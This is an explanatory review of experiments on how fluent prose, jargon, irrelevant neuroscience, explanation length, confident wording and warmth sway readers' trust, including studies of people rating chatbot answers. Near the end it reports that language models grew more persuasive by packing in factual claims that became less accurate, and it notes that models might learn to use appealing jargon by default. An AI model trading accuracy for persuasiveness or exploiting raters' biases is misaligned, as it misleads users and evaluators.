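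It is hard to tell from ordinary ratings whether clear writing makes raters trust an answer. If raters score AI answers for both clarity and correctness, and the two scores rise together, the clear writing may have convinced them, or they may have found an answer clear because they already agreed with it.

### Simplified science articles

Most of the experiments above used single sentences. In *When science becomes too easy* (2016), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues had laypeople read whole science articles written either for the public or for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgment of them. They also seemed to feel less need for an expert. Scharrer and colleagues call this the easiness effect. In some of the team's experiments, warning readers that the topic was complex and controversial reduced the effect but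 didn't remove it.

Perhaps the more worrying effect for chatbot users is that people feel less need for an expert. Someone who gets a simple explanation of a drug interaction may feel able to decide without calling a pharmacist, who could have caught an error.

But besides using easier wording, real popular articles leave out methods and caveats, and they present as fact what a journal article would present as probable. Readers may have been responding to the missing caveats or the greater certainty rather than to the ease of reading. The easiness effect is good evidence that simplified science makes readers more confident, but it is less clear evidence that easy wording is the cause.

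### From trivia statements to AI answers

Of these manipulations, repetition has the strongest support, with a small to moderate effect of around 0.37. The effect of color contrast is smaller and may not be reliable. Rhyme has some support, but from far fewer studies. More complex syntax has slowed readers down without making them more skeptical. Plainer sentence structure is the closest of the four to what a chatbot does when it writes well, so the fluency account has the least support for the manipulation most relevant to this report.

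The contrast experiments used isolated claims about which participants knew almost nothing, so they had little to judge by except how easy each statement was to read. An AI answer usually also offers reasons, examples and details that readers can compare with what they already know, so ease of reading should influence their judgment less. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an effect of 0.17 on news headlines, compared with 0.41 on standard statements.

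However, experiments with colored type may underestimate the effect of good prose on judged truth. Colored type changes how easily people see the words, whereas a well-organized explanation changes how easily they follow the meaning, and Vogel and colleagues' results suggest that people give ease of understanding more weight when judging truth. A long answer can also repeat its main claim in the introduction, body and summary. Ye and colleagues found that rewording a repeated statement didn't significantly change the effect of repetition on judged truth, so a chatbot that restates a point might make it more believable. This is a guess, because the experiments typically separate first exposure from judgment and don't put the repetitions on one page.

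The experiments also test single sentences, while an evaluator typically gives one verdict on a page that may contain thirty claims. A single wrong claim can make the whole answer wrong. Easy prose could lead the evaluator to read quickly past that claim, or it could make the claim stand out. Single-sentence experiments can't detect either effect. In Daniel Oppenheimer's experiments with hard-to-read fonts and faint toner, participants read longer passages, but they judged the author's intelligence rather than whether the claims were true.

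## Experiments on long words, jargon and equations

Experiments on complex writing seem to contradict each other. In some, needlessly long words made readers think less of the writer. In others, readers thought more highly of a text because it contained a meaningless equation or an irrelevant remark about the brain.

### Needlessly long words

*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports five experiments suggesting that using long words to seem intelligent backfires. Daniel Oppenheimer also polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% said they had complicated the language of an essay to make it seem more valid or intelligent. The strategy has some basis, since students who use more long words in their assignments also tend to get better grades.

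In the first experiment, 71 students each read an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English literature, either in the original or in one of two altered versions. For the most complex version, Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest suitable synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. For the moderately complex version, he replaced only every third one. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Oppenheimer counted acceptances as positive and rejections as negative, so scores ran from −7 to 7. The average was 0.67 for the original essays, −0.17 for the moderately complex versions and −2.1 for the most complex ones. Long words didn't seem to help either weak or strong essays.

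Using a thesaurus to lengthen words can make a text worse as well as harder to read, since the longest synonym is often the wrong word. The next two experiments tried to address this problem. In one, 39 students read a paragraph by Descartes in either a simpler or a more complex published translation. In the other, 85 students read the start of a sociology dissertation abstract, either as written or with words of nine or more letters replaced by shorter synonyms. In both experiments, students who read the simpler text rated the author as more intelligent. In the dissertation experiment, the simpler text was the one with mechanically substituted words, so clumsy substitution is unlikely to be the only reason the complex essays did badly.

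The Descartes experiment also bears on Sperber's account of admired but obscure writers. Oppenheimer told half of the students that Descartes had written the paragraph and didn't name an author to the others. If readers give famous authors credit for obscurity, the complex translation should have done better than the simpler one under Descartes's name. It did worse, by about as much as when no author was named. But with around ten students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the name.

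The table gives the results of all five experiments. Except in the first row, ratings are of the author's intelligence, from 1 to 7. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the text's difficulty had no effect. The p-values here are calculated from the test statistics in the paper.

| What varied | Students | Easier text | Harder text | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
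| Synonyms in an essay (admission rating) | 71 | 0.67 | −0.17 and −2.1 | 0.09 |
| Translation, under Descartes's name | 39 in all | 6.5 | 5.6 | 0.06, both rows combined |
| Translation, with no author | | 4.7 | 4.0 | |
| Synonyms in a dissertation abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
| Font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |
| Printer toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Oppenheimer reports the first experiment as significant, but its test statistic, F(2, 70) = 2.46, gives a p of about 0.09. The correlation between complexity and admission rating, which tests for a steady decline, was −0.24 and is significant, with a p of about 0.045. The paper also reports a p below 0.05 for the translation result, but the correct value is about 0.06. The dissertation result has a p of almost exactly 0.05, and the font result is significant only on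 a test that ignores differences in the unexpected direction.

Three experiments with different texts found that needless complexity had an effect in the same direction, but Oppenheimer goes too far in calling that effect "extremely robust". The results cluster close to the threshold for statistical significance, as published results also tend to do when unsuccessful experiments go unpublished. Direct replications would help a great deal, but they are hard to find.

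The last two experiments changed only how the essay was printed. When it was in a hard-to-read italic font, students thought its author slightly less intelligent, as the fluency account predicts. But students who read faint, streaky copies from a printer low on toner rated the author a point more intelligent than students who read normal copies did, and they were much more willing to admit the applicant (2.0 against −1.8). Oppenheimer's explanation is that low toner is easy to recognize, so readers overcorrected for the difficulty it caused. If that is right, telling evaluators why a text is easy or hard to read could make them overcorrect too, but the low-toner result comes from only 27 students.

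It is also unclear whether the long words lowered the students' judgments by making the texts harder to read. Students' ratings of difficulty accounted for part of the effect in the first experiment, but not reliably in the second or third. Some readers may have found the words pretentious, particularly if they had used long words to impress in their own essays. All of these students were judging an author or an application, not the truth of a claim.

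### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science and came to suspect that researchers there admired mathematics they didn't understand. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this on 200 American adults, recruited online, who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They rated the quality of the research in two real abstracts, from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among the Meriam people of Australia's Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications.

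Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random for each participant. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and introduced a mathematical model, TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf, "to describe sequential effects." Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

On average, participants rated an abstract 4.7 points higher when it had the equation. The effect varied with the field of their degree:

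| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

(The intervals follow from the averages and standard deviations that Eriksson reports.)

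Eriksson concludes that the effect was absent among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. That is reasonable for mathematics, science and technology, where the data rule out any large advantage. Only 16 people had degrees in medicine, so the data for that group are compatible with no effect or with a larger effect than in the humanities.

The people with technical degrees didn't clearly mark the abstract down, either. Anyone who recognized the equation as nonsense would have had good reason to, so many of them may have ignored the equation without realizing it was nonsense. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100, so experience of reading research didn't help. Technical training may protect people, but Eriksson couldn't assign degrees at random, and people who choose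 mathematics differ from others in many ways.

Unlike Oppenheimer's long synonyms, the extra sentence added the claim that the researchers had built a model. Someone who couldn't judge the equation might reasonably assume that it made sense and that the study had therefore accomplished more.

In an older and more famous demonstration, from the early 1970s, Donald Naftulin and colleagues introduced an actor to audiences of educators and mental health professionals as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behavior. The actor gave an entertaining lecture full of double-talk, invented words and contradictions, and most listeners rated it favorably. But Naftulin and colleagues had no sensible lecture for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much the nonsense raised or lowered the ratings. The actor was also warm and funny, had an impressive introduction and spoke on a subject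 the audience didn't know. The demonstration shows that people can enjoy an empty lecture, but it can't isolate the effect of technical language.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Researchers have done much more work on explanations that mention the brain. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of well-known psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was circular, since it just repeated that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know.

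Each explanation also came in a version with neuroscience. For the curse of knowledge, this version added that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. Such additions were irrelevant mainly because they "merely translated information already present" into the language of neuroscience, according to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarize the 2008 experiments in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The 81 novices and the 22 students in a neuroscience class rated bad explanations with neuroscience higher than bad explanations without it. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations with neuroscience lower than good explanations without it.

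In the original materials, the neuroscience made the explanations longer. It also broke up the circular sentence, which may have made the circularity harder to spot. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) kept the circular sentence intact by putting the neuroscience in a separate sentence at the end, and addressed the added length by comparing the neuroscience with irrelevant additions from other fields. In four experiments with 385 college students, the neuroscience still made explanations more appealing, and in the first experiment it raised ratings of both good and bad explanations. Students who scored well on tests of analytical thinking were no less susceptible.

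An early study suggested that pictures of the brain were persuasive in themselves, but most attempts to repeat it failed. Farah and Hook (2013) concluded in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* that there was little evidence for this. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found that adding a brain picture to the neuroscience text made no further difference. These results offer some reassurance that a technical look alone doesn't impress readers.

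### Length, jargon and the appeal of the brain

*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) separated the effect of neuroscience from that of length. It compared short and long versions of explanations with and without neuroscience. The long versions without neuroscience got their extra length from superfluous psychological wording. Undergraduates and online workers rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to 3.

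| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.58 |
| Circular explanation | −0.13 |
| With neuroscience | 0.34 |
| Without neuroscience | 0.11 |
| Long | 0.34 |
| Short | 0.12 |

Longer explanations received ratings a little over 0.2 points higher, which is a verbosity bias. Including neuroscience had an independent effect of about the same size. The quality of the explanation had about three times as large an effect as either.

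A second experiment tested whether adding neuroscience could make people prefer the worse of two explanations. Participants read a good explanation and a circular one for the same finding, then chose the more satisfying one or rated them equal. They chose the good explanation in 63.5% of cases when neither contained neuroscience, 72% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did.

Many participants gave the neuroscience as their reason. One wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff." Others saw that naming a part of the brain doesn't explain why something happens. The undergraduates were more likely than the online workers to cite the brain in an explanation's favor, and they accounted for most of the overall difference between the conditions.

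The third experiment asked whether technical vocabulary was responsible. Some explanations used plain phrases such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and others used terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Both kinds averaged about 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations that didn't mention the brain. Jargon added nothing to a plain mention of the brain, so people were apparently responding to the kind of explanation and not to the difficulty of its words. (The ratings for explanations without neuroscience came from the first experiment, so this comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment.)

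People may be impressed whenever an explanation refers to a more basic science. If so, an irrelevant mention of chemistry should make an explanation in biology seem better, just as neuroscience does for one in psychology. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor set out to examine this idea in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. Väth and colleagues describe a follow-up in which people rated explanations in several sciences higher when they included "reductive" information, meaning references to a more basic science.

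Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest a narrower account, that people see the brain as the best explanation of anything mental. In their experiments, people found irrelevant neuroscience more appealing than irrelevant social science or irrelevant information from prestigious natural sciences. The two accounts may be compatible, because neuroscience is the most obvious lower-level science for explaining psychology. On either account, technical detail would be most persuasive when it seems to reveal an underlying mechanism.

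People are also more receptive to research when they like its conclusion. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), participants read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They judged the study sound when its result matched their existing beliefs, and the same study poor when it didn't. As Weisberg and colleagues point out, every version of the article included neuroscience, so the experiments can't show whether neuroscience strengthened this tendency.

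### The size of the neuroscience effect

A 2023 meta-analysis cited by Väth and colleagues combined 60 experiments on laypeople, reported in 28 publications. Adding neuroscience raised ratings by an average of g = 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31), or 0.20 without outliers. An effect of 0.25 means that the average rating with neuroscience is higher than about 60% of the ratings without it. Small studies with null results seemed to be missing, so the true average may be lower.

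The meta-analysis also found that neuroscience had stronger effects on ratings of satisfaction and self-reported understanding than on ratings of how convincing something was or on mock-trial verdicts. Readers can be satisfied without being persuaded, so the experiments on satisfaction probably overstate how much irrelevant neuroscience changes beliefs. Effects were also stronger when the same people saw material both with and without neuroscience. Human raters who compare two AI answers are in a similar position.

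Väth and colleagues' data suggest how unreliable a small experiment can be. From 2008 to 2022, one of them ran a version of the experiment in a university lecture, where 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and raised the circular one's only slightly, from −0.04 to 0.07. This is the reverse of what a simple "allure" would produce. Results varied a lot from year to year, and the pattern stabilized only after about 400 students had taken part.

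The classroom experiment used only one finding. Väth and colleagues used all 18 of the original findings in a preregistered online study with 430 participants, who ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Including neuroscience in the explanations raised ratings mainly among participants with less expertise. Ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and circular explanations, so an experiment with only a few texts could easily overestimate or underestimate the effect of neuroscience.

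### Why jargon sometimes helps and sometimes hurts

The studies in which technical content impressed people differ from Oppenheimer's in several ways. Eriksson and the neuroscience researchers mostly added material to a text, whereas Oppenheimer replaced plain words with longer ones. Their participants judged the quality of research or of an explanation, while his judged an author or an applicant. Many of the explanations in the neuroscience studies were also circular, so they gave no actual reason for what they described.

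In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) varied several of these factors across nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants. In the first three, people read explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. Each of these experiments tested a different level of completeness: circular explanations, minimal ones that gave part of a mechanism, or complete ones that gave every main step. The explanations contained no jargon, jargon added to the plain text, or jargon in place of some of it.

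One circular explanation was that burning scented candles changes how bladder cells replicate and so leads to bladder cancer. In the version with added jargon, the candles changed "base excision repair", a term that means nothing to most laypeople.

The table shows how much adding jargon to an explanation changed the average ratings on seven-point scales. Changes of 0.10 or less were not significant.

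| Explanation | Satisfaction: jargon added | Satisfaction: jargon replacing plain text | Comprehensibility: jargon added | Comprehensibility: jargon replacing plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. When it replaced plain wording in a better explanation, people found the explanation less satisfying and harder to understand. This fits Oppenheimer's results, since the essays and the abstract already had content and the long words only made it harder to understand. Jargon can also impress people who know they don't understand it. When it replaced plain wording in circular explanations, people found them more satisfying but harder to understand.

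Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice when an explanation has a gap, and then assume that the unfamiliar terms fill it. In a later experiment, people reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Invented terms had a similar effect, even though readers can't have learned anything from them. For example, an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases used "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis". The advantage of jargon shrank when participants had to answer a follow-up question that a circular explanation couldn't help them with.

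This differs slightly from readers assuming that an obscure writer is brilliant. Jargon made readers think the source was more expert, but it did so for both complete and circular explanations, so perceived expertise alone can't explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying. Jargon also made readers more inclined to consult an expert, whereas the easiness effect makes them less inclined to. A reader could therefore find a technical answer satisfying and still want a second opinion.

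Cruz and Lombrozo's results suggest that jargon can make evaluators worse at telling good explanations from bad ones, as well as more lenient. In an experiment that tested circular and complete explanations together, adding jargon raised satisfaction with the circular ones by 0.80 points and barely changed satisfaction with the complete ones, so the difference between them narrowed by about the same amount.

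The neuroscience experiments are more mixed. Neuroscience influenced the 2008 novices mainly when the explanation was bad, which also suggests that it made them worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. But Väth and colleagues' online study found no significant evidence that the effect depended on an explanation's quality. In Weisberg and colleagues' choice experiment, people could still choose the better explanation when both included neuroscience, but they had trouble when only the worse one did. A rater who compares two AI answers may therefore be most likely to choose wrongly when the correct answer is plain and the wrong one includes technical details.

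None of these experiments used AI answers. A language model usually chooses technical terms that fit the subject, unlike the thesaurus substitutions in Oppenheimer's experiments, and its answers typically explain more than a circular sentence does. Both differences should make the effects smaller, whether positive or negative. Jargon could still hide a step that doesn't follow. Cruz and Lombrozo also suggest that language models could learn from people that jargon is appealing and use it by default, but they didn't test this.

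### How much expertise protects evaluators

Experts generally did better than novices in these experiments, but a little knowledge may not be enough to help. In the 2008 experiments, students taking a neuroscience course were more attracted to irrelevant neuroscience than novices were. Weisberg and colleagues suggest that students who are learning how the brain works may be more willing to accept the brain as a cause. The same may be true of people who rate AI answers and know enough to recognize a field's vocabulary but not enough to check how an answer uses it.

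Expertise also seems to be specific to a subject. Eriksson's participants all had postgraduate degrees, yet many of them rated research higher because of a meaningless equation. Hiring raters with advanced degrees would therefore protect a company less than it might expect if those raters judge answers outside their own subjects.

People with relevant expertise can still misjudge explanations. Väth and colleagues' online study included 84 people with a PhD or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. They tended to rate explanations with irrelevant neuroscience lower, but some of those with several years in academia still gave circular explanations a two or three on a scale with a maximum of three.

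## Experiments with people reading AI answers

The experiments on trivia, essays and abstracts used text written by people. In a smaller group of studies, people read a chatbot's answers, and researchers varied the wording. Only some of these studies included both right and wrong answers. The others can't distinguish a greater willingness to accept any answer from a poorer ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

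### Polished wrong answers and curt right ones

In a 2026 experiment, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands varied whether a chatbot's wording was polished or curt and whether its content was correct or subtly wrong. All the readers had passed a quiz on the subject, so they had some chance of noticing the errors. Readers rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

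For those two ratings to match, polish must have helped the wrong answers about as much as being right helped the curt ones. Several patterns would fit. These are made-up average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Curt, wrong | Curt, right | Polished, wrong | Polished, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish raises every rating | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Polish hides the errors | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Readers notice neither | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

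Polished prose could make readers more lenient, raising every rating while leaving them able to tell right answers from wrong ones. It could instead hide the errors, so that readers can no longer tell the difference. Or readers might notice neither style nor errors, in which case polish has no effect. Radboud's headline credits the fluent language, which would rule out the third possibility, but the matching ratings alone can't distinguish between the first two. The experiment is therefore evidence of inflated trust, but not yet of what causes it.

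The result is more troubling because the participants had passed a quiz, so they weren't complete novices. But passing a quiz doesn't make someone an expert, and people with a little knowledge are likely to miss subtle errors. People who find a chatbot credible also don't necessarily believe everything it tells them.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured belief more directly. Their 301 American participants each read a language model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

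Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability that the model internally assigned to its answer. Participants never saw that number. The comparison used two measures. The first, calibration error, sorts the estimates into bands and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of estimates in the band) × |average confidence − share of answers that are right|

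Someone who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, when only 60% are, has a calibration error of 0.20. The second measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| | Model's own confidence | People reading its standard explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
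| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| AUC, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the exam questions, people's calibration error was about 0.15 higher than the model's, mostly because they overrated the answers. On the trivia questions, the gap was only 0.02. The gap in discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was large for all three models. If the estimates follow bell curves of equal spread, d′ equals √2 × z(AUC), which gives a d′ of between 0.3 and 0.4 for people and about 1 for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers.

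Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the model's confidence would range evenly from low to high, which made the sets harder than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right but 85% of the larger pool. A participant who expected it to get 85% right would have been accurate about the larger pool but overconfident in the experiment. The selection can't explain much of the result for PaLM 2, which got 50% of the selected questions right and 51% of the full set.

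The first experiment did not test style, because everyone in it read standard explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. The third kind contained no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasons. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. But the long explanations didn't help people spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor favored no difference by about four to one.

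If readers become more confident but no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, the effect is the same as lowering their threshold for accepting an answer. Someone who acts on any answer that seems at least 70% likely to be right will act on more answers if the explanations are longer. As in the repetition experiments, though, readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was so close to chance that it had little room to fall.

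Steyvers and colleagues call the effect a length bias and suggest that people processed the explanations shallowly. That's plausible, but a reader given no reasons has some reason to be less confident than one given several. The model also wrote each version separately, so the versions differed in more than length. For a physics question whose right answer was A, one short explanation began with doubts about A and ended with D as the answer. Comparing the long and short explanations therefore provides good evidence that extra text raises confidence, but weaker evidence that wording does so when the reasoning stays the same.

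Participants who thought they knew a topic well did no better. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.60, against 0.58 for the others, with no evidence of a real difference. This comparison uses self-assessed knowledge, and the participants mostly lacked actual knowledge. When they could choose their own answer to an exam question, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

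GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are now several generations old. Current models get far more questions like these right, so people who trust them too much accept wrong answers less often. The errors that remain are probably harder to notice.

### Doubtful and certain wording

The same experiment varied how sure the model sounded. An explanation could begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each step up made participants clearly more confident, for all three models. The confidence heuristic predicts this result, which also shows that people read tone as a sensible listener would. Tone will therefore mislead them only when it doesn't match how likely the answer is to be right.

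To see what would happen if tone matched confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates in which the model's wording happened to fit its internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. For these estimates, AUC rose to 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o, and calibration error fell for all three. UC Irvine (2025) describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence during the experiment, but the researchers assigned the wording independently of confidence and matched the two afterwards. They also chose the cutoffs for "low" and "high" that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still above the 0.59 for standard explanations.

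In a further experiment with 81 people, the model rewrote its standard explanation to sound less or more sure, instead of writing a new one. This was closer to a pure change of style, and the results were similar. So style can also help people tell right answers from wrong ones when it carries information about accuracy. The change in style didn't make people better at answering the exam questions, since they could recognize a doubtful answer without knowing the right one.

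The wording of a hedge may matter as well as its presence. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in an AI search system, while "It's not clear, but..." did not seem to. The two phrases express about the same doubt, but the first attributes it to the speaker and the second to the topic, and perhaps only the first makes readers trust the answer less.

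### Warm and conversational answers

Warmth adds nothing to an answer's content and doesn't indicate whether it is accurate, so it is a cleaner test of style than length. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that had already answered three correctly and three incorrectly. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot named either the Champawat tigress, which was correct, or the *Anopheles* mosquito.

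The chatbot's manner was one of two things the experiment varied. The researchers produced neutral answers, then had the model rewrite them in a warm style, with emojis, emotional words, "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Each participant used only one chatbot, warm or neutral, and could look things up.

Participants given the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those given the neutral one. The estimated effect was 0.72 on the log-odds scale (p = 0.03), which roughly doubles the odds of agreeing. Someone who would agree with half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would agree with about two-thirds of the warm one's.

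Yazan and colleagues present this as an effect on wrong answers, because the effect on right answers missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.057). But its size was 0.66, almost the same. A version of d′ for log-odds makes the comparison easy (H and F are again the shares of right and wrong answers accepted):

discrimination = ln(H / (1 − H)) − ln(F / (1 − F))

Warmth adds 0.66 to the first term and 0.72 to the second, so discrimination falls by 0.06. The standard error of that difference is about 0.5, so there is no evidence that warmth made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The data suggest that warmth lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer by about 0.7.

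The evidence for the lower threshold isn't strong either. With right and wrong answers combined, the effect was 0.47 and not significant (p = 0.077). The statistical model also controlled for participants' ratings of their general trust in chatbots and of how hard each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave these ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so warmth could have influenced them. Controlling for the ratings may therefore have hidden part of warmth's effect or distorted it.

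Although people agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often, their accuracy didn't drop significantly (p = 0.35). Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick a different wrong one. Warmth also didn't significantly change whether people looked for other sources, so it doesn't seem to have increased agreement by discouraging them from checking.

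On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warmth of the neutral chatbot at 4.8 and of the warm one at 5.7, so the contrast was smaller than it might sound. People apparently find an ordinary chatbot fairly warm, and a colder baseline might have produced a larger difference.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got false information back, in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. Those who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

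Liao and Sundar explain this by the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment, which a conversational style seems to weaken. A chatty answer also seems tailored to the person who asked. But every answer in the experiment was false, so it can't show whether people became more lenient or worse at telling true answers from false ones. (Some participants also had ways to verify the answer, which made a difference to those who used them.)

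Anderl and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Yazan and colleagues, provide the clearest hint that style can make people worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate information. People found information more credible in a conversation than in static, Wikipedia-style text, and they were also worse at detecting inaccuracies in it. The result doesn't isolate the effect of prose, because a conversation differs from an encyclopedia entry in many other ways, including the sense of having asked for the information.

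### Null and contrary results

Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found that giving a chatbot a more human style didn't change how much people trusted it. They showed 606 Dutch adults a two-minute video in which a first responder asks a chatbot about an emergency. The participants had to imagine themselves as the responder and decide whether to send a team into a building. The chatbot's language was either humanlike or machine-like, and participants got varying amounts of information about how reliable it was. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7.

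| What participants learned about reliability | Trust, humanlike language | Trust, machine-like language |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.97 | 4.94 |
| About 75% correct | 4.73 | 4.71 |
| About 75% correct, with colors marking the less certain parts | 4.81 | 4.77 |

The average difference is 0.03 points. Given the spread of the ratings, and assuming groups of similar size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.15 to 0.2 points. That rules out an effect much above 0.2 standard deviations in favor of humanlike language. The experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as that of irrelevant neuroscience (about 0.25), but it could have missed one as small as the original effect of color contrast (0.13).

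A simpler possible explanation for the lack of effect is that participants barely noticed the language. On a five-point scale of how humanlike the chatbot seemed, they rated the humanlike version about 3.1 on average and the machine-like version about 2.9. Kellij and Kerstholt also excluded more than 300 people for rushing through the instructions or the video, so the remaining participants were unusually attentive. People may also care less about a chatbot's manner in an emergency than when asking for trivia.

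Trust did correlate with how intelligent and lively people thought the chatbot was, and with their general readiness to trust AI, but people may have called the chatbot intelligent because they trusted it. The experiment didn't vary the chatbot's accuracy, so it doesn't measure how well people could tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The trust ratings show no sign that people lowered their threshold for trusting the chatbot.

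Xiao and colleagues (2024), whose work Yazan and colleagues review, also found that warmth didn't make people more accepting of a chatbot, though it did reduce their sense of risk. In a comparison of human-written and AI-generated texts, readers found the AI's texts clearer and more engaging but judged the two equally competent and trustworthy. Readers therefore don't seem to automatically trust a text more when it is easier or more enjoyable to read.

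One experiment on etiquette in AI chatbots, which followed earlier work on simpler kinds of automation, found an effect in the opposite direction. Politeness made users less susceptible to the chatbot's errors. The reason is unclear, but a polite answer may sound more like a suggestion than an instruction, which would leave users freer to disagree. Users could have accepted fewer errors either because they were more reluctant to accept any answer or because they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

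These results don't cancel out the positive ones, because nearly every experiment tested a different kind of style, such as emojis and enthusiasm, a chatty manner, humanlike phrasing in an emergency or ordinary politeness. None of these is evidence about the content, but they have little else in common, so they probably wouldn't all have the same effect. The Radboud experiment is the most relevant of the group because it compared eloquent with curt wording, while the other styles aren't quite what people mean by sophisticated prose.

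### Many facts at once

Some of the strongest effects of AI text come from how much information it contains. In a 2025 *Science* study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had a large number of people discuss political issues with language models. The models were more persuasive when their messages included many factual claims. The techniques that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate.

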